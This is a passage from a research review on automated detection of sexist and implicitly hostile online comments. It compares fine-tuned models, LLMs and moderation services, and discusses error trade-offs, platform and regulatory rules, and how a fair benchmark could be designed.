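| Religious or modesty advice | 35 | Generalisation within a longer story | 21 |
| Neutral debate about roles, money or law | 22 | Prescribed or benevolent gender roles | 20 |
| Attack on one particular woman | 12 | Sarcasm, metaphor or insult to one woman | 9 |
| Derogatory generalisation about women | 8 | Victim blaming | 9 |

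Most of the comments that the trained models missed are implicit, and GPT-5.6 Terra caught them. This is the best evidence that greater model capability helps with implicit hostility in particular, since the small models did not learn to recognise it from thousands of local labels.

The false alarms fit the other claim better. One commenter wrote, "Sister, the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice." All three Egyptian annotators read this as religious advice, but GPT-5.6 Terra labelled it sexist, probably because of a different standard for sexism rather than a misreading. Many people outside Egypt would also call the comment sexist, so the disagreement is partly about what the label should cover, and the LLM could learn these annotators' standard only from local labels. It is less clear that the eight derogatory generalisations are errors, because the definition covers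 stereotypes about women.

Four LLMs built for Arabic, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, did much worse. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.693, just below the 0.702 of a simple model that used only word frequencies. Training on a lot of Arabic text evidently did not make up for a lack of general capability or labelled examples. But across the five LLMs, adding a handful of labelled comments to the prompt raised macro-F1 in 35 of 40 comparisons, by four points on average.

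### The same trade-off in English and French

Two earlier studies of general toxicity show a similar pattern. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, relabelled comments from five existing datasets and compared fine-tuned models with LLMs on 982 of them. They conclude that fine-tuned models consistently do better, but the differences in detecting toxicity are tiny:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
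|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

A two-point gap could easily be due to chance with this many comments. The LLMs caught more of the toxic comments but also wrongly flagged more non-toxic ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's F1 to 0.72 and Claude's to 0.70, mostly because the models then flagged fewer toxic comments.

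Training made a much clearer difference when the models had to name the broad kind of group a comment was about, such as ethnicity, religion or "other". BERT scored 0.79 and the best zero-shot LLM 0.66. The LLMs often confused "other" with neighbouring categories, and the boundaries between them are hard to guess without examples.

TRuST is weak evidence about gender because only 87 of its test comments are about gender, including nine about men. In addition, GPT-3 wrote 40% of the test comments, and the models were about 20% more accurate on those than on comments by people.

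In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an LLM with 4 billion parameters, on comments from a French video game forum. The first attempt made the model worse. Only 4% of the training comments were toxic, and the model learned to label almost everything harmless. The table shows the effect of each later change on 1,388 test comments, half of them toxic.

| Training | Accuracy | Share of toxic comments caught |
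|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 65.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 26.7% |
| Toxic comments repeated more often | 82.3% | 71.8% |
| More weight on the final verdict | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| Practice on pairs of good and bad answers | 86.5% | 84.9% |

When a model is trained on written reasoning, the explanation is much longer than the verdict, so it dominates what the model learns. To counter this, Delaval and colleagues started both parts at a weight of 1. After each pass through the data, they multiplied the verdict's weight by a set factor and divided the explanation's weight by the same factor. With a factor of 5, each word of the verdict counts 625 times as much as a word of the explanation after two passes.

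The trained model beat GPT-4o, which reached 84.4%. GPT-4o missed fewer than 1% of the toxic comments but flagged 30% of the harmless ones, while the trained model missed 15% and flagged 12%. As in Arabic, local training mainly changed the balance between the two types of error.

GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than the trained model, at 87%, without any training. This result needs caution because GPT-4o-mini helped label the data. Any comment it labelled harmless kept that label, and a person checked only the less certain cases. Delaval and colleagues argue that this gave it no advantage, since people agreed with the automatic labels they sampled. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the explanations that the trained model learned from, so the comparison does not cleanly test a general LLM against local knowledge.

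### Sending the uncertain comments to a debate

A system can also combine a trained model with larger LLMs. Alajmi and Pergola, in *When in Doubt, Consult*, did this for sexism with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B:

1. The small model classifies the comment. If its confidence is above a set threshold, its verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, a larger LLM gives six opinions in the roles of a linguist, a psychologist, a gender studies scholar, a legal scholar, a victim of sexism and an ordinary reader.
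3. In each role, the LLM responds to at least one of the other opinions and can change its verdict.
4. An LLM summarises the debate, and another LLM acting as judge makes the final decision.

They tested this on EDOS, the English sexism benchmark, and EXIST 2025, a set of tweets with newer slang. The table shows macro-F1.

| System | EDOS | EXIST 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 0.64 | 0.71 |
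| GPT-5.2, zero-shot | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| The same model with improved training | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Improved training and debate | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on EDOS, which is the strongest result in favour of training on labelled examples. Most of the gain came from adding training data from other sexism datasets, giving rare classes more weight and tuning the cut-off between sexist and not sexist. The debate added only one or two points.

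But GPT-5.2 had only a simple prompt. When Alajmi and Pergola varied only the debate prompts, adding formal definitions of sexism raised the average score for agreement with the labels from about 0.45 to 0.57. A fuller prompt might have closed part of the gap for GPT-5.2.

The debate helped much more when the system had to name the kind of sexism. For "prejudiced discussion", F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.85. For backhanded compliments it rose from 0.23 to 0.97, which implies that the system found all 18 of them with a single false alarm. That is surprisingly good for a category the original annotators often disagreed on, and 18 examples are too few to rely on.

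Debate also sharply lowered F1 on support for the mistreatment of individual women, from 0.41 to 0.19 at best. EDOS separates victim blaming from neutral statements about risk, and the small model had learned that boundary from the labels. The debate introduced other defensible boundaries, which moved its classifications away from the benchmark's.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* routes each comment by the information it lacks instead of by the small model's confidence. A small model handles comments whose intent is plain. If a comment alludes to a person or event, an LLM first writes an explanation for a trained model to read. If its meaning depends on missing context, LLM agents infer that context using their notes from earlier cases. The design assumes that model capability and training help with different comments, which fits the errors in Arabic.

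### Training with a written rule

Local labels are expensive, so it matters how many a model needs. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added written rules to the training process. They used Jigsaw dataset comments that mention women, men, transgender people or other genders. A model trained on few such comments may learn to treat any mention of a gender as a sign of toxicity.

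Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The new method calculates three losses for each comment. *L*₀ comes from the comment alone, *L*₊ from the comment with a good rule and *L*₋ from the comment with a bad rule. Training then reduces

*L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋),

where λ sets the influence of the rules and γ, here 0.1, sets the relative influence of the bad one. The good rule asks for a judgement based on context and actual meaning. The bad rule calls a comment toxic whenever it contains a gender term. Because of the minus sign, the model gains by being less likely to reach the correct label when it follows the bad rule. The test prompts contain neither rule.

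The table shows F1 on toxic comments, averaged over the four gender groups.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.591 | 0.494 |
| Good rule added to each comment | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| All three versions, with no minus sign | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| New method | 0.773 | 0.695 |

For Llama, more than two-thirds of the improvement came from training on three versions of each comment, and the rest came from the minus sign. With a tenth of the training data, roughly 1,900 comments, the new method reached a macro-F1 of 0.767, compared with 0.761 for ordinary training on all the data.

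A written rule can therefore replace many labelled examples, which weakens the claim that local labels are necessary. However, the wording matters. A rule limiting Llama to stereotypes about identity lowered macro-F1 from 0.864 to 0.827, probably because other insults were also labelled toxic. Results also varied between groups. With a different bad rule, macro-F1 was 0.83 for comments that mention transgender people but about 0.87 for each of the other three groups.

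These labels cover any kind of toxicity in comments that mention gender, so a crude insult with no gendered meaning counts. Gao and colleagues also did not include a leading LLM in their comparison, so it is unclear whether one could match the trained models without any labels.

### Results from newer models

Several results suggest that newer LLMs are better at detecting subtle hostility. Gemini 3 Flash caught far more toxic neologisms than GPT-4o. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, DeepSeek V3 agreed well with human labels on hostile sexism, with a kappa of 0.64, but poorly on benevolent sexism, at 0.25. The gap was much smaller for two more recent LLMs, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.54 and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it narrowed partly because these models agreed less with the human labels on hostile sexism, and the texts are parliamentary speeches,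 which are more formal than online comments.

Newer LLMs still disagree with local judgements, as GPT-5.5 did with the expert who labelled a sample of the Polish comments.

Whether a fine-tuned model outperforms an LLM can also depend on which LLM is tested. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, slightly above GPT-5.6-luna at 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Detecting sexism is a different task, but results could vary by LLM there too, so SetFit's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 doesn't show that it would outperform other LLMs of the same generation.

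GPT-5.6 Terra appears to be the newest LLM with published results on sexist comments. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but on hate speech in general. No one seems to have published tests of the Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families on implicit hostility about gender. We can't predict how those models would do from the failures of Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4o.

On present evidence, capability seems to matter most for working out what a comment implies, and local labels for learning where a community draws the line. The existing studies can't separate the two properly, because they usually compare a strong LLM that has seen few or no labels with a weak model that has seen thousands. A better experiment would give successive generations of LLM the same comments under four conditions:

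- a short definition;
- the annotators' full guidelines;
- the guidelines and labelled comments from another country;
- the guidelines and the same number of labelled local comments.

If the difficulty shrinks as models become more capable, the newest LLMs should do nearly as well under the first two conditions as under the last. If local examples are essential, they should help every generation of model by a similar amount, and comments from another country should help much less. The researchers would need to score implicit and explicit comments separately and get test labels from a second group of local annotators, because a model that has learned only the first group's habits would lose its advantage on the second group's labels.

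## What the errors mean for moderation, and how to test for them

A detector can leave a hostile comment up or flag a harmless one. F1 combines these errors in one number, so two detectors with the same F1 can affect a comment section very differently.

### The cost of each error

Hostile comments that stay up can drive people out of a discussion. Ofcom's *A safer life online for women and girls*, a consultation document from the British communications regulator, describes how pile-ons can stop women from expressing themselves online and sometimes from doing their jobs. It adds that misogynistic speech is often legal but, at scale, can normalise harmful beliefs among boys and men. Scale matters particularly for implicit hostility, because three hundred sarcastic replies may make a woman leave even if a detector that scores each reply separately rates none of them as serious.

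Koch and colleagues cite research in which hostile attention pushed women and gender minorities out of public conversation. None of this evidence distinguishes implicit from explicit hostility, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from the comments that detectors tend to miss.

Wrongful flags often affect people who object to hostility. Koch and colleagues read all 575 comments in *GENDIS* that treated gender positively and found that some mentioned violence, femicide or abuse to condemn it. These comments share much of their vocabulary with hostile ones, and when detectors misjudged a supportive comment, they most often labelled it negative. Someone describing her own abuse faces the same risk, because she has to name what happened to her. Wrongful removal and missed abuse can both lead the same women to censor themselves or leave a platform.

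### What moderation services miss and remove

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of five services that websites can use to screen comments. The table shows the services' errors on 33,000 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, half of them hateful.

| Service | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 25% | 13% |
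| Google Natural Language | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective API | 55% | 22% |

Google's service missed the fewest hateful posts but flagged half of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's did nearly the opposite. Some of this difference comes from the cut-offs, which a website can change. The companies may also have updated their services since they were tested.

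Overall, the services judged posts about women most accurately. On ToxiGen, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for posts about women and from 0.49 (no better than chance) to 0.86 for posts about LGBTQ+ people. A platform that tests only for misogyny could therefore overlook a worse problem with hostility to transgender people, although these figures don't separate gender identity from sexual orientation.

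To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in misjudged posts and measured how the scores changed. Group names such as "gay" and "Muslim" raised the scores of harmless posts, and pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the reasons they recorded for misses, depending on the service, and counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the reasons for false alarms. They also disputed some of the labels, judging 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful.

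*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that streamers on the video site Twitch use to screen their live chat. The researchers sent it more than 107,000 comments in private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. Its misogyny filter caught 19% of the misogynistic comments, but only 3.9% of those from the ToxiGen dataset.

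AutoMod seems to have relied heavily on slurs. When the researchers took 110 offensive, slur-free comments that it had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur for that group, AutoMod blocked all of them. Even at a milder setting, it also flagged 89.5% of harmless sentences, such as educational or empowering remarks, that were built around sensitive phrases. GPT-4o wrote those sentences from only 20 phrases, so the exact rate may not apply to real chat.

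LLMs did better than AutoMod when the researchers gave them Twitch's guidelines. Replacing an old filter with an LLM may therefore reduce misses considerably, even if the LLM still has trouble with implicit hostility.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the moderation service on the social network Bluesky had labelled only six of 27 harmful posts, a sample too small for a precise estimate. Some of the posts were probably missed for reasons unrelated to a detector's understanding, because human moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or a system has flagged.

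### One comment, several verdicts

Whether a comment stays up can depend on which system a platform uses. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on over 1.3 million English sentences built from templates. A typical hateful sentence had the form "All [group] are [insult]", sometimes followed by a call for action against the group. The average score for these sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, with GPT-4o at 0.57.

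These scores exaggerate the disagreement, because the systems use different cut-offs. Mistral's service flagged sentences above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so the two can reach the same verdict even when their scores differ, while a score of 0.5 from both would be flagged only by OpenAI's. Gender was also among the more consistent categories. However, the template sentences are openly hateful, and the systems may disagree more about implicit comments, which leave more to interpretation.

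Scores differed more when friendly sentences contained slurs. For statements that called people great but referred to them by an anti-Black slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of at least 0.85 and OpenAI's service gave at most 0.15. Low scores are appropriate when the slur is reclaimed, and high scores when a policy treats any use of the word as harmful.

Chance and Chang tested this problem on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, including 100 posts with a slur against women. At least five members of the targeted community labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority label (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and was highest for the slur against women. WildGuard, a filter made mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

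Changing the policy can reduce such errors, but it can also let more abuse through. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

### Are LLMs too sensitive?

In 2024, LLMs had a reputation for flagging too much. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three datasets of implicit hate. Mixtral's recall on Latent Hatred was 20 to 50 percentage points above its precision, depending on the prompt, which means many of its flags were wrong. The models misclassified some harmless posts about sensitive groups and events, such as a news headline about vandals who targeted the home of Black women.

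Even then, the finding didn't apply to every LLM. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more balanced and missed slightly more than it wrongly flagged. The over-sensitivity also largely disappeared on ToxiGen, whose harmless sentences tend to avoid either sensitive groups or sensitive topics.

Later results are mixed. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that general-purpose LLMs wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. Four safety filters wrongly flagged fewer but could miss more harmful items, especially those involving harms their documentation doesn't cover. A general-purpose LLM with a low false-alarm rate can also miss harmful content. OLMo-2-7B rarely raised false alarms, but it let through a statement that disabled children shouldn't be allowed in public schools.

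Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged harmless Arabic comments about religion or gender roles, while Gemini 3 Flash flagged very few of the easier safe sentences in the Chinese neologism test. Newer LLMs seem to be better at finding hostility but still tend to flag harmless comments that resemble it.

A platform might try to limit the damage by sending uncertain cases to human reviewers. This works only if an LLM's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways and found that the scores clustered in a narrow range, however hard the dataset was. Newer models may do better, but a platform should check this before relying on their confidence scores.

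### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when hostile comments are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of the hostile comments and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The table applies these figures to 10,000 comments at the rates Koch and colleagues found in India and Nigeria.

| | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that are hostile | 2.5% | 9.2% |
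| Hostile comments caught | 200 | 736 |
| Hostile comments missed | 50 | 184 |
| Harmless comments flagged | about 488 | 454 |
| Precision | 29% | 62% |

In general, if *p* is the share of comments that are hostile, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless comments that the detector flags,

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Although the detector is equally good in both countries, most of its flags would be wrong in India and most would be right in Nigeria. The Indian estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 1,500 comments. The share of hostile comments has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so precision could be between 22% and 35%.

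Real services may do worse. Amazon Comprehend had the best balance of errors on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, but at those error rates its precision at the Indian share would be about 13%. The harmless posts in that corpus are probably harder to classify than ordinary comments, so this estimate is pessimistic.

A detector with 29% precision is far too imprecise for automatic deletion but can still help human moderators, who would read 688 flagged comments instead of 10,000 and find 200 of the 250 hostile ones. A platform could also hold a flagged comment for review or stop recommending it, which does less damage than deletion if the flag is wrong. For automatic deletion to reach 90% precision in the Indian case, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 22 of the 9,750 harmless comments.

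The average false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate among comments about gender. About 30% of the Indian comments refer to gender. If all 488 false alarms were among those comments, the detector would flag more than one in six harmless remarks about gender, despite an overall false-alarm rate of only 5%.

### What platforms and regulators require

Platform rules often leave room for dispute about gendered generalisations. Twitch's community guidelines, which Shukla and colleagues quote, ban behaviour that encourages "discrimination, denigration, harassment, or violence" based on protected characteristics. A claim that women are too emotional to lead would plausibly count as denigration. The guidelines also permit some otherwise forbidden words when a user clearly means them as empowering or affectionate. AutoMod's treatment of harmless sentences is hard to reconcile with that exception.

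Platforms that use a vendor's default policy also adopt its definitions, which Chance and Chang compare. OpenAI's hate category covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on gender and other characteristics. Llama Guard 3's definition covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people. ShieldGemma's policy prohibits attacks on protected groups but allows positive references to them. The statement that men should cherish and protect women might count as demeaning under Llama Guard's definition and as a permitted positive reference under ShieldGemma's, so a correct classification under one policy could be an error under the other.

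Most major platforms at least partly automate much of their moderation, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It's unclear how many decisions LLMs make, because automated moderation also includes word lists and smaller classifiers. For instance, Shukla and colleagues suspect that a list of banned terms on Twitch removes some messages before AutoMod can evaluate them.

Many websites will soon have to replace Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. Moderation systems disagree so much that a replacement may flag some comments Perspective would allow and allow others it would flag. Researchers will also be unable to rerun earlier tests, and Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw didn't disclose the date or version of its model.

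In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms responsible for protecting people from illegal content and from content harmful to children. Ofcom enforces these duties and has published codes on how to meet them. On November 25, 2025, it added guidance on nine areas where technology firms can do more to protect women and girls (Ofcom, 2025). Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) presents measures such as testing how people could abuse a feature and giving moderators specialist training.

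Ofcom's guidance has limited force. *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025), from the technology law society SCL, calls it voluntary, although Ofcom plans to report on how individual companies respond. *What does Ofcom's VAWG guidance mean for women and girls*, from the domestic abuse charity Refuge, adds that it includes "foundational steps" that Ofcom expects firms to take to meet their legal duties. Lawful implicit misogyny aimed at adults may fall outside those duties, leaving platforms to decide largely under their own rules how to moderate it.

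### A test that measures both errors

A platform needs to know which hostile comments a detector misses, which harmless ones it flags, and how often its flags would be right in a particular community. Each existing dataset provides part of the data needed to test all three.

| Element | Where it exists | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written comments with their threads | *ToxiREX*; ImplicIT-Mis, with headlines | Annotators read several texts to label one |
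| Hostile terms newer than the model | Cui and colleagues' lexicon, in part | Each new model needs newer terms |
| Harmless comments on the same topics | *GENDIS* | Counter-speech and reclaimed words take extra searching |
| Random and selected samples | *GENDIS* | Many labels for each hostile comment |
| Every annotator's label | *GENDIS*, *ModelCitizens* | Several annotators for each comment |
| Results by language and target | *GENDIS* for language; *BeyondGender* for men and women | Each group needs enough comments of its own |
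| Checks of the reasons given | ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+ | Trained readers must judge each explanation |

The test should include each comment's thread, and annotators should see it. In the Bluesky study, annotators couldn't reliably judge some replies because they hadn't seen the thread. Researchers could run each detector with and without the thread, and include harmless comments from the same threads to check that the detector isn't just reacting to the topic.

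For each new term, researchers should record the date of the earliest hostile use they can find and compare it with the end of the model's training data. They also need older hostile terms for comparison, and harmless comments that use the new term. Real comments are better than the machine-written sentences that Cui and colleagues used, but they take longer to find. Koch and colleagues collected the comments in *GENDIS* between May 2025 and February 2026, but some may have been written much earlier. Keeping part of the test private reduces the risk that later models train on it, but makes the labels harder for others to check.

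Random samples take the most work to label. To measure a recall of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, researchers need 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² = 64 hostile comments. Finding that many would mean labeling about 2,560 random comments at the Indian rate, or about 700 at the Nigerian rate. If three annotators each labeled every comment, at 30 seconds per label, the Indian sample would take 64 hours of work. If only half of the hostile comments were implicit, measuring recall on the implicit ones alone would take twice as long.

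Koch and colleagues needed 13,500 labels to find about 220 negative comments among the 4,500 random comments in *GENDIS*, or around 60 labels for each negative comment. Searching for gender-related terms reduces the labeling needed. It produced a sample in which 66% of the comments referred to gender, about twice the share in the random sample. Researchers should report the two samples separately, because the selected comments provide enough implicit hostility to compare detectors, while the random ones show how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

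A test that leaves out disputed comments is easier than real moderation. In *GENDIS*, annotators agreed that 362 comments referred to gender but not on whether they were negative, neutral or positive. Koch and colleagues excluded these comments when they scored the models' judgements of stance. Nigeria accounted for 306 of them, almost a fifth of its gender-related comments, so the omission affects the countries unequally. A better test would report results separately for unanimous and disputed comments, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did in Arabic. For disputed comments, the LLM could be asked to estimate what share of annotators would object.

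An average can also hide poor performance in some languages. GPT-5 nano's macro-F1 on stance in *GENDIS* was 0.62 for English comments but 0.36 for those in languages outside each country's main list. The second group is small and an LLM identified the languages, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Testing ten combinations of language and target with 64 hostile comments each would require 640 hostile comments. At the Indian rate, finding them would take at least 25,600 randomly sampled comments, so most of these comparisons have to use selected samples.

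Researchers can compare targets with less work by changing only the group that a sentence names. *When to Invoke* does this and measures how much an LLM's toxicity scores vary. The method suits a sentence such as "they should not be allowed to live here", which is hostile whoever "they" are. It works less well for gender stereotypes, because telling women to stay in the kitchen draws on a history that telling men to do so doesn't. The paper's method for correcting uneven scores tells the LLM to give nearly equal ones, so equal scores after the correction don't show whether it understood the sentences.

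Models' explanations need human review, because plausible wording is weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict. Chance and Chang found that different models' explanations had an average similarity above 0.9 out of 1, even though their verdicts often differed. When the researchers added definitions to the prompt, the models used words from those definitions whichever verdict they gave. For all three slurs, "reclamatory" became one of the two most characteristic words in explanations of why a use was derogatory.

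Two readers could therefore rate each explanation without knowing which model wrote it. Researchers could then remove the fact the explanation depends on. If the explanation is that a comment is hostile because it mocks the woman in the headline, they could replace the headline with one about the weather. If the LLM still labels the comment hostile, the headline probably wasn't the reason.
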